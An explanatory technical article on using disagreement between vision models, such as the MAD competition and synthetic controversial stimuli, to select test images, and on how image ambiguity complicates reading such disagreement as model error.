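# Disagreement between vision models as a way to find test images, and what it says about ambiguity and model error

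## What it can mean when vision models disagree about an image

A vision model is a program that takes an image and returns information about what it shows, in the simplest case the name of a category such as "pier" or "barbershop". Two vision models often return different answers for the same image. Since about 2020, researchers have used such disagreements to choose test images. They run several models over a large collection of photographs and study the ones on which the models differ most. Early work used models that sort photographs into fixed categories, while later work uses multimodal models, which answer written questions about an image.

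When vision models disagree about an image, one of them may have made a mistake. People might also reasonably give more than one answer for the image, in which case the disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

### From photograph to label

Much of this research uses classifiers, models that choose from a fixed list of categories. The list usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers keep its 50,000 validation images out of training and use them for testing.

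*Models and pre-trained weights*, a page in the documentation for the PyTorch software library, shows how to classify an image with a network named ResNet-50. Software first resizes the image and rescales its pixel values to match the network's training data. The result then passes through a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. These intermediate numbers are the image's features. The network learns to compute them during training, and images with similar content tend to have similar features. The last layer produces one score z(c) for each class c, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k)), where the sum runs over all classes k. The class with the highest probability is the top label.

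A tester who compares only top labels can't see how much the models' probabilities differ. Suppose one classifier gives a photograph of a shoreline a probability of 0.48 for "lakeshore" and 0.46 for "seashore", and another gives it 0.46 for "lakeshore" and 0.48 for "seashore". Their top labels differ, although their probabilities are nearly the same. Two other classifiers might both answer "lakeshore", one at 0.95 and one at 0.40, and the tester would record that they agree.

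Vision models can differ in their outputs and in their internal features, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews measures of both kinds of difference. Output disagreement means that models give different labels, probabilities or answers for the same image. Representational divergence means that models arrange the same set of images differently in their internal features, whatever labels they output. Models can disagree in their outputs on a single image, but representational divergence requires a set because it concerns which images lie near each other and which lie far apart.

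Models can disagree in their outputs without differing in their representations, and they can differ in their representations without disagreeing in their outputs. If two classifiers have identical features but one has the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped at the last step, they disagree about every cat and every dog. Two other classifiers could both label every mug "coffee mug" while one groups the mugs internally by colour and the other by shape. As Klabunde and colleagues explain, if outputs differ and the final layer does not fully account for it, then features must differ somewhere, but models with matching outputs need not have matching features. They conclude that one cannot in general expect measures of the two to correlate. A set of images chosen for representational divergence could therefore consist of photographs that every model labels identically.

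### Two meanings of red-teaming

Some researchers call the search for such images red-teaming. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term to Cold War military simulations, in which the enemy team was red and the home team was blue. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged attacks on a building or a network, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

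In public discussion, "red-teaming" now often means writing prompts that coax a chatbot into harmful or forbidden output. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people signed up to try this on eight language models, for example by getting a model to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objects that this meaning leaves out all AI systems other than language models. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

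For vision models, red-teaming means searching for inputs that expose weaknesses in a model or differences between models. The goal is not to elicit harmful output, and the images may be ordinary photographs. In some contests, a difference between models is enough. Re-Align (2026), a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, asked its Red Team entrants for 1,000 images that make the models' features diverge as much as possible. Red Teams in the *Community Event* (2025) at CCN, a neuroscience conference, had to find differences in features among models that one would expect to be alike. An entry can do very well at either task without revealing a flaw in the NIST sense.

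### Why testers look for disagreement

The usual way to find a model's mistakes is to compare its answers with correct ones, which people have to supply. This takes a lot of work. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, collected 19 judgements on each of 10,668 image-label pairs, more than 200,000 in total, and then 14 more on each of most of those pairs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with seven annotators they had trained, and had to keep revising the guidelines because new edge cases kept turning up.

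A computer can run two models over millions of unlabelled photographs and rank the photographs by how much the models' answers differ, so people need to look only at the top of the list. *Let's disagree to agree* (Cheung, Grant and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about its own search, which covers 1,355 vision models. Other researchers create the images instead of searching for them. An image made or chosen so that two models give confident, incompatible answers is called a controversial stimulus.

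Nakkiran and Bansal observed that two networks of the same design, trained separately, disagree on new images about as often as each one is wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) builds on this observation with a proof that the two rates are equal on average if the training runs, taken together, are well calibrated. For example, on all the images for which 70% of runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog", two runs picked at random differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Good calibration means that 70% of these images show cats and 30% show dogs, so a single run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42.

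This result means that accuracy can be estimated from unlabelled images, but only as a rate over many images. It doesn't show which run was wrong about a particular photograph, and it assumes that each image has one correct label.

### When two answers cannot both be right

In the MIT poster *Disagreement Engineering*, Cheung, Grant and colleagues list reasons for studying disagreement between models. The first is that it "guarantees at least one model is wrong".

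If an image has exactly one right label, they are correct. Two different labels cannot both match it, and possibly neither does. If an image has two right labels, each model can give one of them and neither has made a mistake. One ImageNet photograph has the official label "barbershop". Volkov and colleagues also accept "television", "vase" and "wall clock" for it, because those objects are plainly in the room. A model that answers "barbershop" and a model that answers "wall clock" disagree, and both are right. (The MIT poster also features the Dress, the 2015 photograph that split viewers between blue-and-black and white-and-gold, which makes it an odd companion for the slogan.)

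ImageNet records one label per image, and the usual accuracy score counts any other answer as wrong, even if it also fits the image. When two models disagree, at least one of them must therefore miss the recorded label. Together with the models' accuracies, this limits how often they can disagree. For example, PyTorch offers two trained versions of ResNet-50, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. They must disagree on at least 4.7% of images, the gap between their accuracies before rounding, and can disagree on at most 43.0%, the sum of their error rates.

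A model can miss the recorded label and still be right about the picture. According to Volkov and colleagues, 33.3% of the ImageNet validation images contain objects from several ImageNet classes, and 3.8% contain no object from any of them. More than a third of the images in the field's most widely used test set therefore do not have exactly one correct label. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the images with no ImageNet object.

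The measured share of images with several correct labels depends on how thoroughly annotators look for them. Earlier relabelling projects found shares between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues found a higher share, which they attribute to their exhaustive approach. All of these figures are for the whole dataset. The share is probably higher among images that models disagree about, since a second prominent object gives a model something else to name, but this can't be determined from the overall figures.

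Asking a narrower question helps only partly. Parrish and colleagues asked people whether one given label, such as "bird", applied to an image, so other objects in the scene should not have mattered. Even so, 38.5% of the image-label pairs had no two-thirds majority for either "yes" or "no". That share would be lower for ordinary photographs, because the pairs came from a contest to find images that a machine had labelled wrongly.

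People largely agreed on the remaining 6,564 pairs, and the MIT slogan holds for these. In 4,070 of them (62%), at least one of six Google classifiers contradicted the human answer and at least one matched it. Each of these disagreements includes a model error, meaning a wrong answer on an image where people agree on the right one.

In 710 more pairs, all six classifiers contradicted the human answer. Since the question allows only "yes" or "no", all six must have given the same wrong answer, so a search for disagreement would have missed every one of these pairs. The six classifiers were variants of a single design, which probably made shared errors more common than in a more varied group.

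### Where disagreement comes from

At least seven things can make models disagree, and several may be at work in one image.

- The picture may contain several objects. In an example from *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), a photograph with the ImageNet label "desk" also shows a monitor and a coffee mug.
- The picture may lack the evidence that would settle the question. Another photograph in the same work shows a shore, with nothing in the frame to distinguish a lake from the sea.
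- The classes may overlap or have unclear boundaries. ImageNet has one class for "sunglass" and another for "sunglasses", as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) points out, and no photograph could show which is right.
- One model may have made a real mistake, such as labelling a bat "bird". Raters in the study by Parrish and colleagues named visual similarity of this kind as a reason for 55% of the 710 errors that all six classifiers shared.
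- Chance differences between training runs may decide the answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes patients whose diagnosis depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Another seed would have given an equally good model and a different diagnosis.
- The models may have received different versions of the image. If the software for one classifier crops a group photograph to its centre and the software for another keeps the whole frame, a dog at the edge reaches only one of them. PyTorch warns that there is "no standard way" to preprocess images and that the wrong method can lead to incorrect outputs.
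- The score itself may produce the difference, which makes it a scoring artefact. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* gives a case that involves Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), a measure of how alike two models' internal arrangements of a set of images are. In a set that mixes dogs, cars and furniture, all competent classifiers look alike, because they all keep those broad groups apart. The same photograph of a dog can therefore count towards a high divergence score in a set of dogs and a low one in a mixed set.

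An image is ambiguous when people can defend more than one answer about what it shows. This can happen because it contains several objects, lacks the evidence needed to choose between labels, or involves classes with unclear boundaries. If one model labels a photograph of a desk and monitor "desk" and another labels it "monitor", both labels are correct. If they label a shore "lake" and "sea", one label is false, even if the photograph doesn't show which. That error is of little use to a tester, because a careful person could do no better with the same photograph and the false label doesn't point to a defect that anyone could repair.

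Disagreement caused by chance is harder to interpret. A different random seed can change a model's label for an ambiguous image from "lakeshore" to "seashore", but it can also affect whether a model labels an obvious bat correctly. Disagreement between two training runs is therefore not enough to tell whether an image is ambiguous or a model has made an error.

Cheung and colleagues are more careful in their 2024 paper than on the poster, writing that disagreement can reveal either common failures among models or something incongruous in the images themselves. Both readings also appear in a paper about language models, *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026). Gorbett and Jana measure how improbable one model's answer is according to a second model, and they treat a high value as a sign that the answer is wrong, as when a model gives 1942 as the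 year the United States entered the Second World War. In their introduction, they also recommend this score for picking out "hard or ambiguous examples" from training data.

Their experiments support only the interpretation that disagreement indicates model error. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the score separates wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The score is less effective when both models lack the same knowledge. But MMLU and the trivia and arithmetic questions in their other tests all have answer keys, so each question was known to have one right answer before either model answered it.

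## Finding photographs on which two classifiers differ most: the MAD competition

*I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, an early complete version of the method for natural photographs. People judge the images on which two classifiers disagree most, and their judgments determine the classifiers' ranking. The eleven classifiers in the original competition are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

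### From synthetic images to found photographs

The idea came from vision science. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) compared models that predict how good an image looks to people. Its program started with a distorted photograph and changed the pixels to make one model's score as high as possible, then as low as possible, while keeping the other model's score fixed. This produced two images that one model scored equally and the other scored very differently. If people could easily say which looked better, that was evidence against the model that scored them equally.

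Wang and Simoncelli tried this on two measures of image quality, mean squared error (the average squared difference between pixels) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Five people, one of them an author, compared 200 pairs of images. At medium and high levels of distortion, the participants found images with equal mean squared error much easier to tell apart than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM did better. Wang and Simoncelli point out that such a test can falsify one model but does not fully validate the other. Some of their images exposed faults in both.

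Synthesizing images can take a lot of computing, and the results may look highly unnatural, as Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2021) note in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*. Ma, Duanmu and colleagues, in *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, avoided both problems by searching a large collection of existing images. Wang and colleagues then adapted the search to classifiers, which return a category instead of a score.

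### Ranking the disagreements

The MAD competition used 168,000 photographs downloaded from Flickr. The search covered 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out rare and abstract ones, and was limited to photographs uploaded after 2013 to avoid overlap with ImageNet. Nobody labelled or cleaned the photographs before the eleven classifiers predicted a label for each one. The classifiers' accuracies on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 73.3% for ResNet34 to 85.4% for WSL-ResNeXt101.

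Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs. For each pair, the program kept the 30 photographs with the greatest distance between the two models' top labels, leaving 55 × 30 = 1,650 images for people to check. This total depends on the number of models, not the size of the pool, so a pool of a billion photographs would need no extra labelling. Adding a twelfth classifier would add another 11 × 30 = 330 images.

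The simplest distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't, but then every disagreement ties with every other. Wang and colleagues used WordNet instead, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. In WordNet a tripod is a kind of rack, a rack is a kind of support, a support is a kind of device, and so on up to "entity" at the top. The distance between two labels a and b adds up the weights of the links on the shortest path between them:

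d(a, b) = Σ w(e), with w(e) ∝ 2^(−l)

The sum is over the links e on the path, and l is the depth, counted from the top, of the more general of the two categories that each link connects. A link's weight therefore halves with each level down.

Because the weights shrink this fast, the distance depends mostly on where the two paths meet. If they meet at depth L, the distance is between 2 × 2^(−L) and 4 × 2^(−L), up to a constant factor, no matter how many steps the labels are below that point. In the paper's examples, "fountain" and "church" are 0.0859 apart, while "drake" and "American coot", both water birds, are 0.0037 apart. The first distance is 23 times the second, so the paths from "fountain" and "church" meet four or five levels nearer the top than those from the two birds.

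Wang and colleagues justify the weighting by arguing that mistaking a chihuahua for another breed of dog is more acceptable than mistaking it for a watermelon. Networks with similar designs and the same training photographs probably differ on many fine distinctions, and a list full of disputed dog breeds would be little help in judging which network is better. The weighting also makes the annotators' work easier, since anyone can tell a dog from a watermelon but few people know every breed.

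Measuring disagreement by WordNet distance probably has a side effect, though. Things that look alike, such as two water birds, are often close together in WordNet, while things that merely appear in the same photograph, such as guacamole (a food) and the mortar that holds it (a tool), can be far apart. A large distance can therefore mean either that one model has made an absurd mistake or that the models have named two different objects in the scene.

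### Keeping only confident conflicts

The program also discarded every photograph for which either classifier gave its top label a probability below 0.8. This would exclude a shoreline for which both classifiers split their probability about evenly between "lakeshore" and "seashore". If the classifiers' top labels differ on a remaining photograph, each gives the other's label a probability of at most 0.2, so the photograph is close to a natural version of a controversial stimulus.

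Wang and colleagues had two reasons for this filter. A low-confidence mistake probably lies near the boundary between two classes, so it offers less information about how to improve the model. The pool also contained photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, which a classifier is bound to get wrong. They count such a mistake as a real failure if the classifier makes it with high confidence.

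The filter affects which kinds of ambiguous photographs reach the annotators. If a photograph lacks the evidence to settle what it shows, a well-calibrated classifier should spread its probability over several labels, and the filter removes the photograph. A photograph of two clearly visible objects can pass, because each model may assign a high probability to the object it names. A sample of confident conflicts therefore can't be used to estimate how often unclear pictures cause classifiers to disagree.

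A fixed confidence threshold also treats classifiers unequally. A classifier that rarely reaches 0.8 contributes only its most confident predictions, while an overconfident one contributes many more of its guesses. Wang and colleagues concede that their use of confidence is "not perfectly grounded". Confidence filters can also help find images on which models agree with each other but contradict the dataset's label. *Consensus vs. Controversy* (2026) requires an average confidence of at least 0.6 from the agreeing models and flags 2,271 possible label errors this way.

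To keep the sample varied, the program retained at most three images that a classifier had given the same label. The researchers also excluded images that were not natural photographs.

### Both right, one right, both wrong

Five graduate students in computer vision volunteered as annotators. For each image, they judged separately whether it contained the object that each of the two classifiers had named. If they answered no for both, nobody looked for the correct label, because people find it hard to pick one class out of 1,000.

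Of the 1,650 images, exactly one classifier was right on about 883 (53.5%), both were right on about 543 (32.9%), and both were wrong on about 224 (13.6%).

When one classifier is right and the other wrong, the image exposes a model error and counts in favour of the correct model, which is the purpose of the competition. Some of these errors have an obvious source. A classifier might confidently answer "snorkel" for an underwater scene without a snorkel, or "toaster" for toasted bread. Others came from misleading colours, shapes or textures, or from unusual views of familiar objects, such as manhole covers in shade or partly out of sight.

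The images on which both classifiers were right contradict the paper's definition of a correct label. Wang and colleagues define a single class f(x) for every photograph x and call a label correct if it equals f(x), so two different labels can't both be correct. But they measured correctness by asking annotators whether a photograph *contains* an object, and a photograph of guacamole in a mortar contains both.

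Wang and colleagues noticed the conflict and call this outcome "theoretically impossible" under their formulation but "not uncommon in practice". They suggest restricting the pool to photographs with a single salient object, but that would require screening the pool, and much of the method's appeal is that it needs no screening. They also reasonably take the outcome as a sign that both classifiers perform well, but the classifiers can still differ in which object they name. WSL-ResNeXt101 tended to name objects in the foreground and EfficientNet-B7 objects in the background, and neither tendency is a mistake when the task is to say what the photograph contains.

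Neither the WordNet distance nor the confidence filter ensures that an image has only one right answer. On a third of the images, no model was wrong, even though the program had picked the sharpest and most confident disagreements in the pool.

The 32.9% also leaves out some of the ambiguity in the sample. If more than three of the five annotators found an image difficult to label, the researchers replaced it with the next one on the list, so the results exclude the most doubtful photographs. They decided the rest by majority vote, counting a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one. Parrish and colleagues found that people often disagree on yes-or-no questions like these, so some of the 883 apparent errors may also be open to dispute.

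On the remaining 13.6%, both classifiers were wrong in different ways. The program could not find errors that both classifiers shared, which can be common. VGG16BN and ResNet34, two of the competitors, gave the same wrong label on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a collection of images that are hard for classifiers.

### What the ranking showed

For each pair of classifiers, Wang and colleagues computed both accuracies on the pair's 30 images and divided one by the other. They then took the principal eigenvector of the matrix of these ratios, which gives each classifier a single score. A good result against a strong classifier raises this score more than the same result against a weak one.

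Images on which both classifiers are wrong do not affect the ratio, and images on which both are right move it towards 1. Suppose that, of 30 images, only classifier A is right on 12, only classifier B is right on 4, both are right on 10 and neither is right on 4. The ratio is (12 + 10) / (4 + 10), or about 1.6. Without the ten images on which both are right, it would be 12 / 4 = 3. Two different labels can both be right when a photograph shows several objects, so such photographs can make two models look more alike than their errors would suggest.

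The final MAD ranking resembled the ranking by ImageNet accuracy. The ranks in the paper's table give a correlation of 0.87 (the text gives 0.89), where 1 would mean identical rankings. EfficientNet-B7 and WSL-ResNeXt101 took the top two places in both rankings, but in opposite orders. PNASNet-5-Large fell from third by ImageNet accuracy to seventh in MAD. VGG16BN, an older design, finished one place ahead of ResNet101 in MAD, although its ImageNet accuracy was lower (73.4% against 77.4%).

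Wang and colleagues suggest that VGG-like networks may generalise better to hard images than ResNet-like networks. One place in a ranking, based on 30 images per pair, is weak evidence for this. They did check that the ranking was stable, and with more than 15 images per pair it correlated at above 0.90 with the ranking from all 30. But a high correlation is unsurprising, because the smaller samples are part of the larger one.

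The MAD paper acknowledges the method's limits and recommends it as a complement to ordinary accuracy tests. The method compares models with each other and gives no absolute measure of performance. A classifier that is right on 60% of its MAD images might be right on 80% of all photographs or on 95%, because the program picked those images for the disagreement they caused. The method also assumes that the competitors are reasonably good. Two poor classifiers would disagree almost everywhere, and arbitrary mistakes that reveal little about either would fill the top of the list. The paper also acknowledges that WordNet distance doesn't fully match how people understand labels.

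The MAD paper proposed bringing Bayesian probability into the selection of images as a next step. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. Its method, CODA, uses agreement and disagreement among the candidate models to choose which examples people should label, and updates its estimate of which model is best as the labels come in. On a collection of 26 tasks, CODA cut the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70% compared with the previous best method. Its goal is narrower than MAD's, since it looks for the best model and not for the most revealing mistakes.

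### Later competitions

Yan and colleagues applied the MAD competition to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a category to every pixel of an image. They compared ten models on more than 100,000 web photographs and scored disagreement by how little the models' segmented regions overlapped. To avoid collecting the same failure repeatedly, they selected images separately for each of 20 object categories and excluded objects of unusual size. Seven people then outlined the objects by hand in the 833 selected images.

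The models did much worse than in the original competition between classifiers. On the usual 0-to-1 score for overlap with the human outlines, 84.7% of the values were below 0.6, although all ten models scored above 0.6 on PASCAL VOC, the standard benchmark they were trained on. Both models in the pair failed on most of the selected images, compared with 13.6% in the original competition. The images were almost as hard for the other eight models, so their difficulty was less specific to the pair than one might expect from how the program chose them.

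Part of this difference probably comes from the task. Two classifiers can both be right when one names the guacamole and the other names the mortar, but a segmentation model has to account for every object it knows. Two segmentation maps that barely overlap cannot both match the same human map. Yan and colleagues also used no confidence filter, so their sample could include images on which both models were unsure. They measured failure on a continuous scale, so their figures are only roughly comparable with a count of yes-or-no answers.

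The version by Ma and colleagues is still used for models of image and video quality. *From Global to Granular* (2026) describes it as a way to find failures that ordinary benchmarks miss. *MDS-VQA* (2026) applies it to video by holding one model's predictions fixed and searching for the videos that another model rates most differently. *HIFC-IQA* (2026) uses it to compare a new image-quality model with an existing one, CLIP-IQA, and treats the outcome as proof of the new model's strength. But the evidence is a figure showing representative pairs of images, which is closer to an illustration than a test.

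Other researchers have applied the procedure to text, where it is normal for two different answers to be good. In *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024) selected instructions to which two language models gave the least similar responses. Human judges could pick a winner or declare a tie. The researchers expected some ties between two good responses and treated them as legitimate, whereas the original paper had to call such an outcome theoretically impossible.

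In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. They used 450 pairs of answers on which two of the reward models differed most. They removed the option of a tie, so the language model Claude Sonnet 4 had to choose the better answer in each pair. On a sample of 200 pairs, its choice matched the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

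The reward models agreed with this judge on between 24.9% and 91.6% of their pairs, and the average over all ten was 49.9%. The method keeps this average close to 50%, because when two reward models prefer opposite answers and the judge must choose one, the judge agrees with exactly one of them, whether both are excellent or both are poor. This is a clear case of the limit that Wang and colleagues described.

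A forced choice can also turn a matter of taste into an error. In one published case, the question is what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers explain that lemmings do not commit mass suicide. The judge preferred the more comprehensive answer, so the reward model that favoured the shorter one lost the point, although either choice is defensible.

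## Synthetic images built to split two models, shown to people

The MAD competition could use only the conflicts already in its pool of photographs. A program can also make images, changing the pixels until two models give incompatible answers. Such images are useful to researchers who study human vision. Classifiers that do well on a test set mostly agree about it, so researchers can seldom use the test set to tell which classifier works more like a person. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) gives the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. That network could be very accurate and still have little in common with human vision.

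Golan and colleagues built images to make pairs of classifiers disagree, and many of the images looked like nothing to people. Five years later, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nearly the same goal in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. Their images mostly looked like handwritten digits, and people read some of them in two ways. The two projects differed mainly in which images their searches could produce.

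### Scoring a conflict

The score that Golan and colleagues use takes two models, A and B, and two classes, a and b. It is high when A finds class a in the image and B finds class b:

c(x) = min{ pA(a), 1 − pA(b), pB(b), 1 − pB(a) }

Here pA(a) is the probability, according to model A, that image x contains an object of class a.

Suppose a is the digit 7 and b is the digit 3. Model A gives a probability of 0.96 for a 7 and 0.08 for a 3, while model B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.15 for a 7. The four terms are 0.96, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.85. The score is the smallest of these, 0.85, so a high term can't make up for a low one. If A gave the 3 a probability of 0.70 instead, the second term and the score would both fall to 0.30, even though A's top label would still be 7.

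Softmax would rule this out because its probabilities must add up to 1. Golan and colleagues gave every class its own yes-or-no output, so that a model could detect two digits in one image, or none, as a person might. They also rescaled each model's outputs so that a given probability meant roughly the same thing for every model, which the MAD competition did not do.

### When at least one model must be wrong

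Golan and colleagues write that if two models disagree, at least one must be incorrect, "no matter how we choose to define correctness". This is true for images with a high score on this formula, but not for every image. The photograph of a barbershop with a wall clock was a counterexample to much the same claim in the MIT poster.

The reason is that each model also rules out the other's class. Model A's output amounts to two statements, that the image contains a 7 and that it does not contain a 3. Model B's output amounts to the opposite two. Whatever the image contains, exactly two of the four statements are false:

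- If it contains only a 7, both of B's statements are false.
- If it contains only a 3, both of A's are.
- If it contains both digits, each model is wrong to rule out the other's digit.
- If it contains neither, each model is wrong to report its own.

A top label doesn't rule out other labels, since "barbershop" and "wall clock" can both be true of one photograph. A softmax classifier's probabilities must sum to 1, so if it gives 0.95 to "barbershop", it has at most 0.05 left for "wall clock", however well it detected the clock. Even the separate outputs that Golan and colleagues used call for some caution, because the networks learned from images with one object each and had no examples of two digits side by side.

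The guarantee doesn't exclude ambiguity either. If half of all people see a 3 in an image and the other half see a 7, the best prediction of their answers is 0.5 for each digit, so a model that is 90% sure of 3 and a model that is 90% sure of 7 are both overconfident. But neither has missed an answer that people agree on, so this is not a model error in the sense that matters to a tester, and the image gives no reason to prefer one model to the other. Someone has to show the image to people to find out whether they agree on an answer.

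### Starting from noise

Each image began as random noise. A program calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, adjusted all the pixels to raise it, and repeated this until the score stopped rising. One published example took 373 steps to become an image that one model classified as a 7 and another as a 3. If the final score was below 0.85, the program started again from fresh noise, up to five times. Golan and colleagues considered a score of 0.75 sufficient.

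The researchers started from noise so that anything recognisable in the finished image had to come from the models. As a check, they also ran the search from real handwritten digits. The same model did best, but some images still showed traces of the original digit.

### Images that mean nothing to people

The first experiment used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that many kinds of model classify almost perfectly. Golan and colleagues compared nine models. Most were discriminative, meaning that they learn only to map images to labels. Two were generative models, which learn what images of each digit look like and classify a new image by how well it fits each digit. Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), the more elaborate of the two, has a separate network for each digit. The other, a Gaussian kernel density estimator (KDE), compares an image with the training examples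 pixel by pixel.

The researchers chose 20 synthetic images for each of the 36 possible pairs of nine models, 720 in all, and mixed in 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. They could give several digits a high rating or rate all ten at 0%.

When both models in a pair were ordinary discriminative classifiers, the images were generally meaningless to people. The two networks confidently classified what looked like noise, one as a 7 and the other as a 3. These images are evidence of error in both models, and they are not ambiguous the way a sloppy 4 that resembles a 9 is.

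How much these results count is debatable. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that such classifiers learn to tell classes apart, not necessarily to tell a class from an arbitrary non-object. There is no reason to expect a network trained only on digits to be good at recognising when an image contains none. Golan and colleagues had anticipated this objection by also training one of their nine models on scrambled digits, letters and patches of photographs, all labelled as containing no digit. That model still found digits in meaningless images, but it predicted people's ratings of the synthetic images better than the version without the extra training (a correlation of 0.50 against 0.43).

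The images changed when a discriminative classifier was paired with ABS, a generative model. The result was almost always a recognisable digit, and it was the digit that ABS had identified. To raise the probability of a 7 under ABS, the program has to make the image resemble the 7s ABS was trained on, which in effect limits the search to images that look like digits.

### Which models predicted people best

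The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. ABS does not work well on photographs, so Golan and colleagues included a hybrid, the Joint Energy Model (JEM-20), which learns both to classify images and to recognise which images are typical of its training data. Two of the other models had been trained adversarially, on images with small alterations designed to cause misclassification.

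The researchers made 20 synthetic images for each of the 21 possible pairs of seven models, 420 in total, and added 60 ordinary photographs. They ran the experiment twice, with new images and 30 new people each time, and the two runs gave nearly identical results.

Pairs of ordinary discriminative classifiers again produced images in which people couldn't recognize any of the categories. To compare the models, Golan and colleagues correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings, then averaged the correlations across people. The table lists these averages for some of the models.

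| Task | Model | Type | Synthetic images | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ABS | generative | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Digits | Gaussian KDE | generative | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Digits | small VGG | discriminative | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Photographs | JEM-20 | hybrid | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Photographs | ResNet-50 | adversarially trained | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Photographs | VGG-16 | discriminative | 0.17 | 0.89 |
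| Photographs | Gaussian KDE | generative | 0.08 | 0.13 |

ABS predicted people's judgments best on digits, and JEM-20 did on photographs, when synthetic and ordinary images were counted together. Golan and colleagues take this as a hint that human recognition also involves some knowledge of how images of each category are produced. The evidence is suggestive at best. On ordinary digits, every discriminative model predicted people's judgments better than ABS did, and on ordinary photographs VGG-16 did better than JEM-20. On the synthetic photographs alone, JEM-20's lead over the adversarially trained networks was not statistically significant. Being generative is also not enough, since the Gaussian KDE, which did well on digits, misclassified 61% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

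No model reached the noise ceiling, the accuracy one could expect given that people differ among themselves. Its lower bound is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. Every model fell significantly short of this bound in both experiments, so people's answers shared a pattern that no model captured.

As in the MAD competition, the results on synthetic images show how the models compare but don't measure how well any of them does in general. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) makes the same point about an experiment with pairs of faces. Controversial pairs, unlike randomly chosen ones, revealed which of six networks best predicted how different two faces look to people.

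The instructions in the CIFAR-10 experiment also affect what its ratings mean. In pilot runs, a minority of participants rated every category at zero for any image that did not look natural. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that each image held hints of at least one category, asked them to rate any such hint at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. This approach is reasonable if the aim is to learn which category an image resembles most, but the ratings can't be used to count how many images people would otherwise have said contained none of the categories. The participants who rated digits had no such encouragement.

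### The same conflict among images that look like digits

Wei and colleagues wanted images that different people would read differently, so images that nobody could read were useless to them. They criticized earlier methods, including the one used by Golan and colleagues, for producing too many unreadable images, and generated theirs with a diffusion model.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can remove a little at a time until a new image remains, one that resembles its training data. The model used by Wei and colleagues had learned from MNIST, so by default it drew digits. At each step, their program also nudged the image in the direction that reduced a loss, a number measuring how far the classifiers' outputs were from the desired ones. They used two kinds of guidance:

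- Controversial guidance involves two classifiers. For the digits 3 and 7, the loss comes to −log p1(3) − log p2(7), which is lowest when the first classifier is sure of a 3 and the second is sure of a 7.
- Uncertainty guidance involves only one classifier and pushes it towards equal probabilities for the two digits.

Controversial guidance produces images that two networks confidently classify as different digits, whereas uncertainty guidance produces images about which a single network is uncertain. The loss for controversial guidance rewards almost the same thing as the score of Golan and colleagues. It has no separate terms for ruling out the other network's digit, but these classifiers use softmax, so a high probability for one digit keeps the others low.

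Wei and colleagues also used a network they call a digit judgment surrogate to help steer the drawing. To train it, they showed 20,000 synthetic images to 400 people and asked only whether each image was a digit. They kept the answers of 276 people after dropping those who failed too many checks. The surrogate learned to predict what share of people would say yes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. It helps steer the drawing towards images that people accept as digits, but not towards images they would disagree about, so a perfectly clear 3 would score highly.

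To be kept, every image needed a surrogate score above 0.5. For controversial guidance, both classifiers also had to give the intended answers with a probability above 0.9. For uncertainty guidance, the classifier's two highest probabilities both had to exceed 0.4. Guidance from five classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a vision transformer, produced 10,000 images of each kind.

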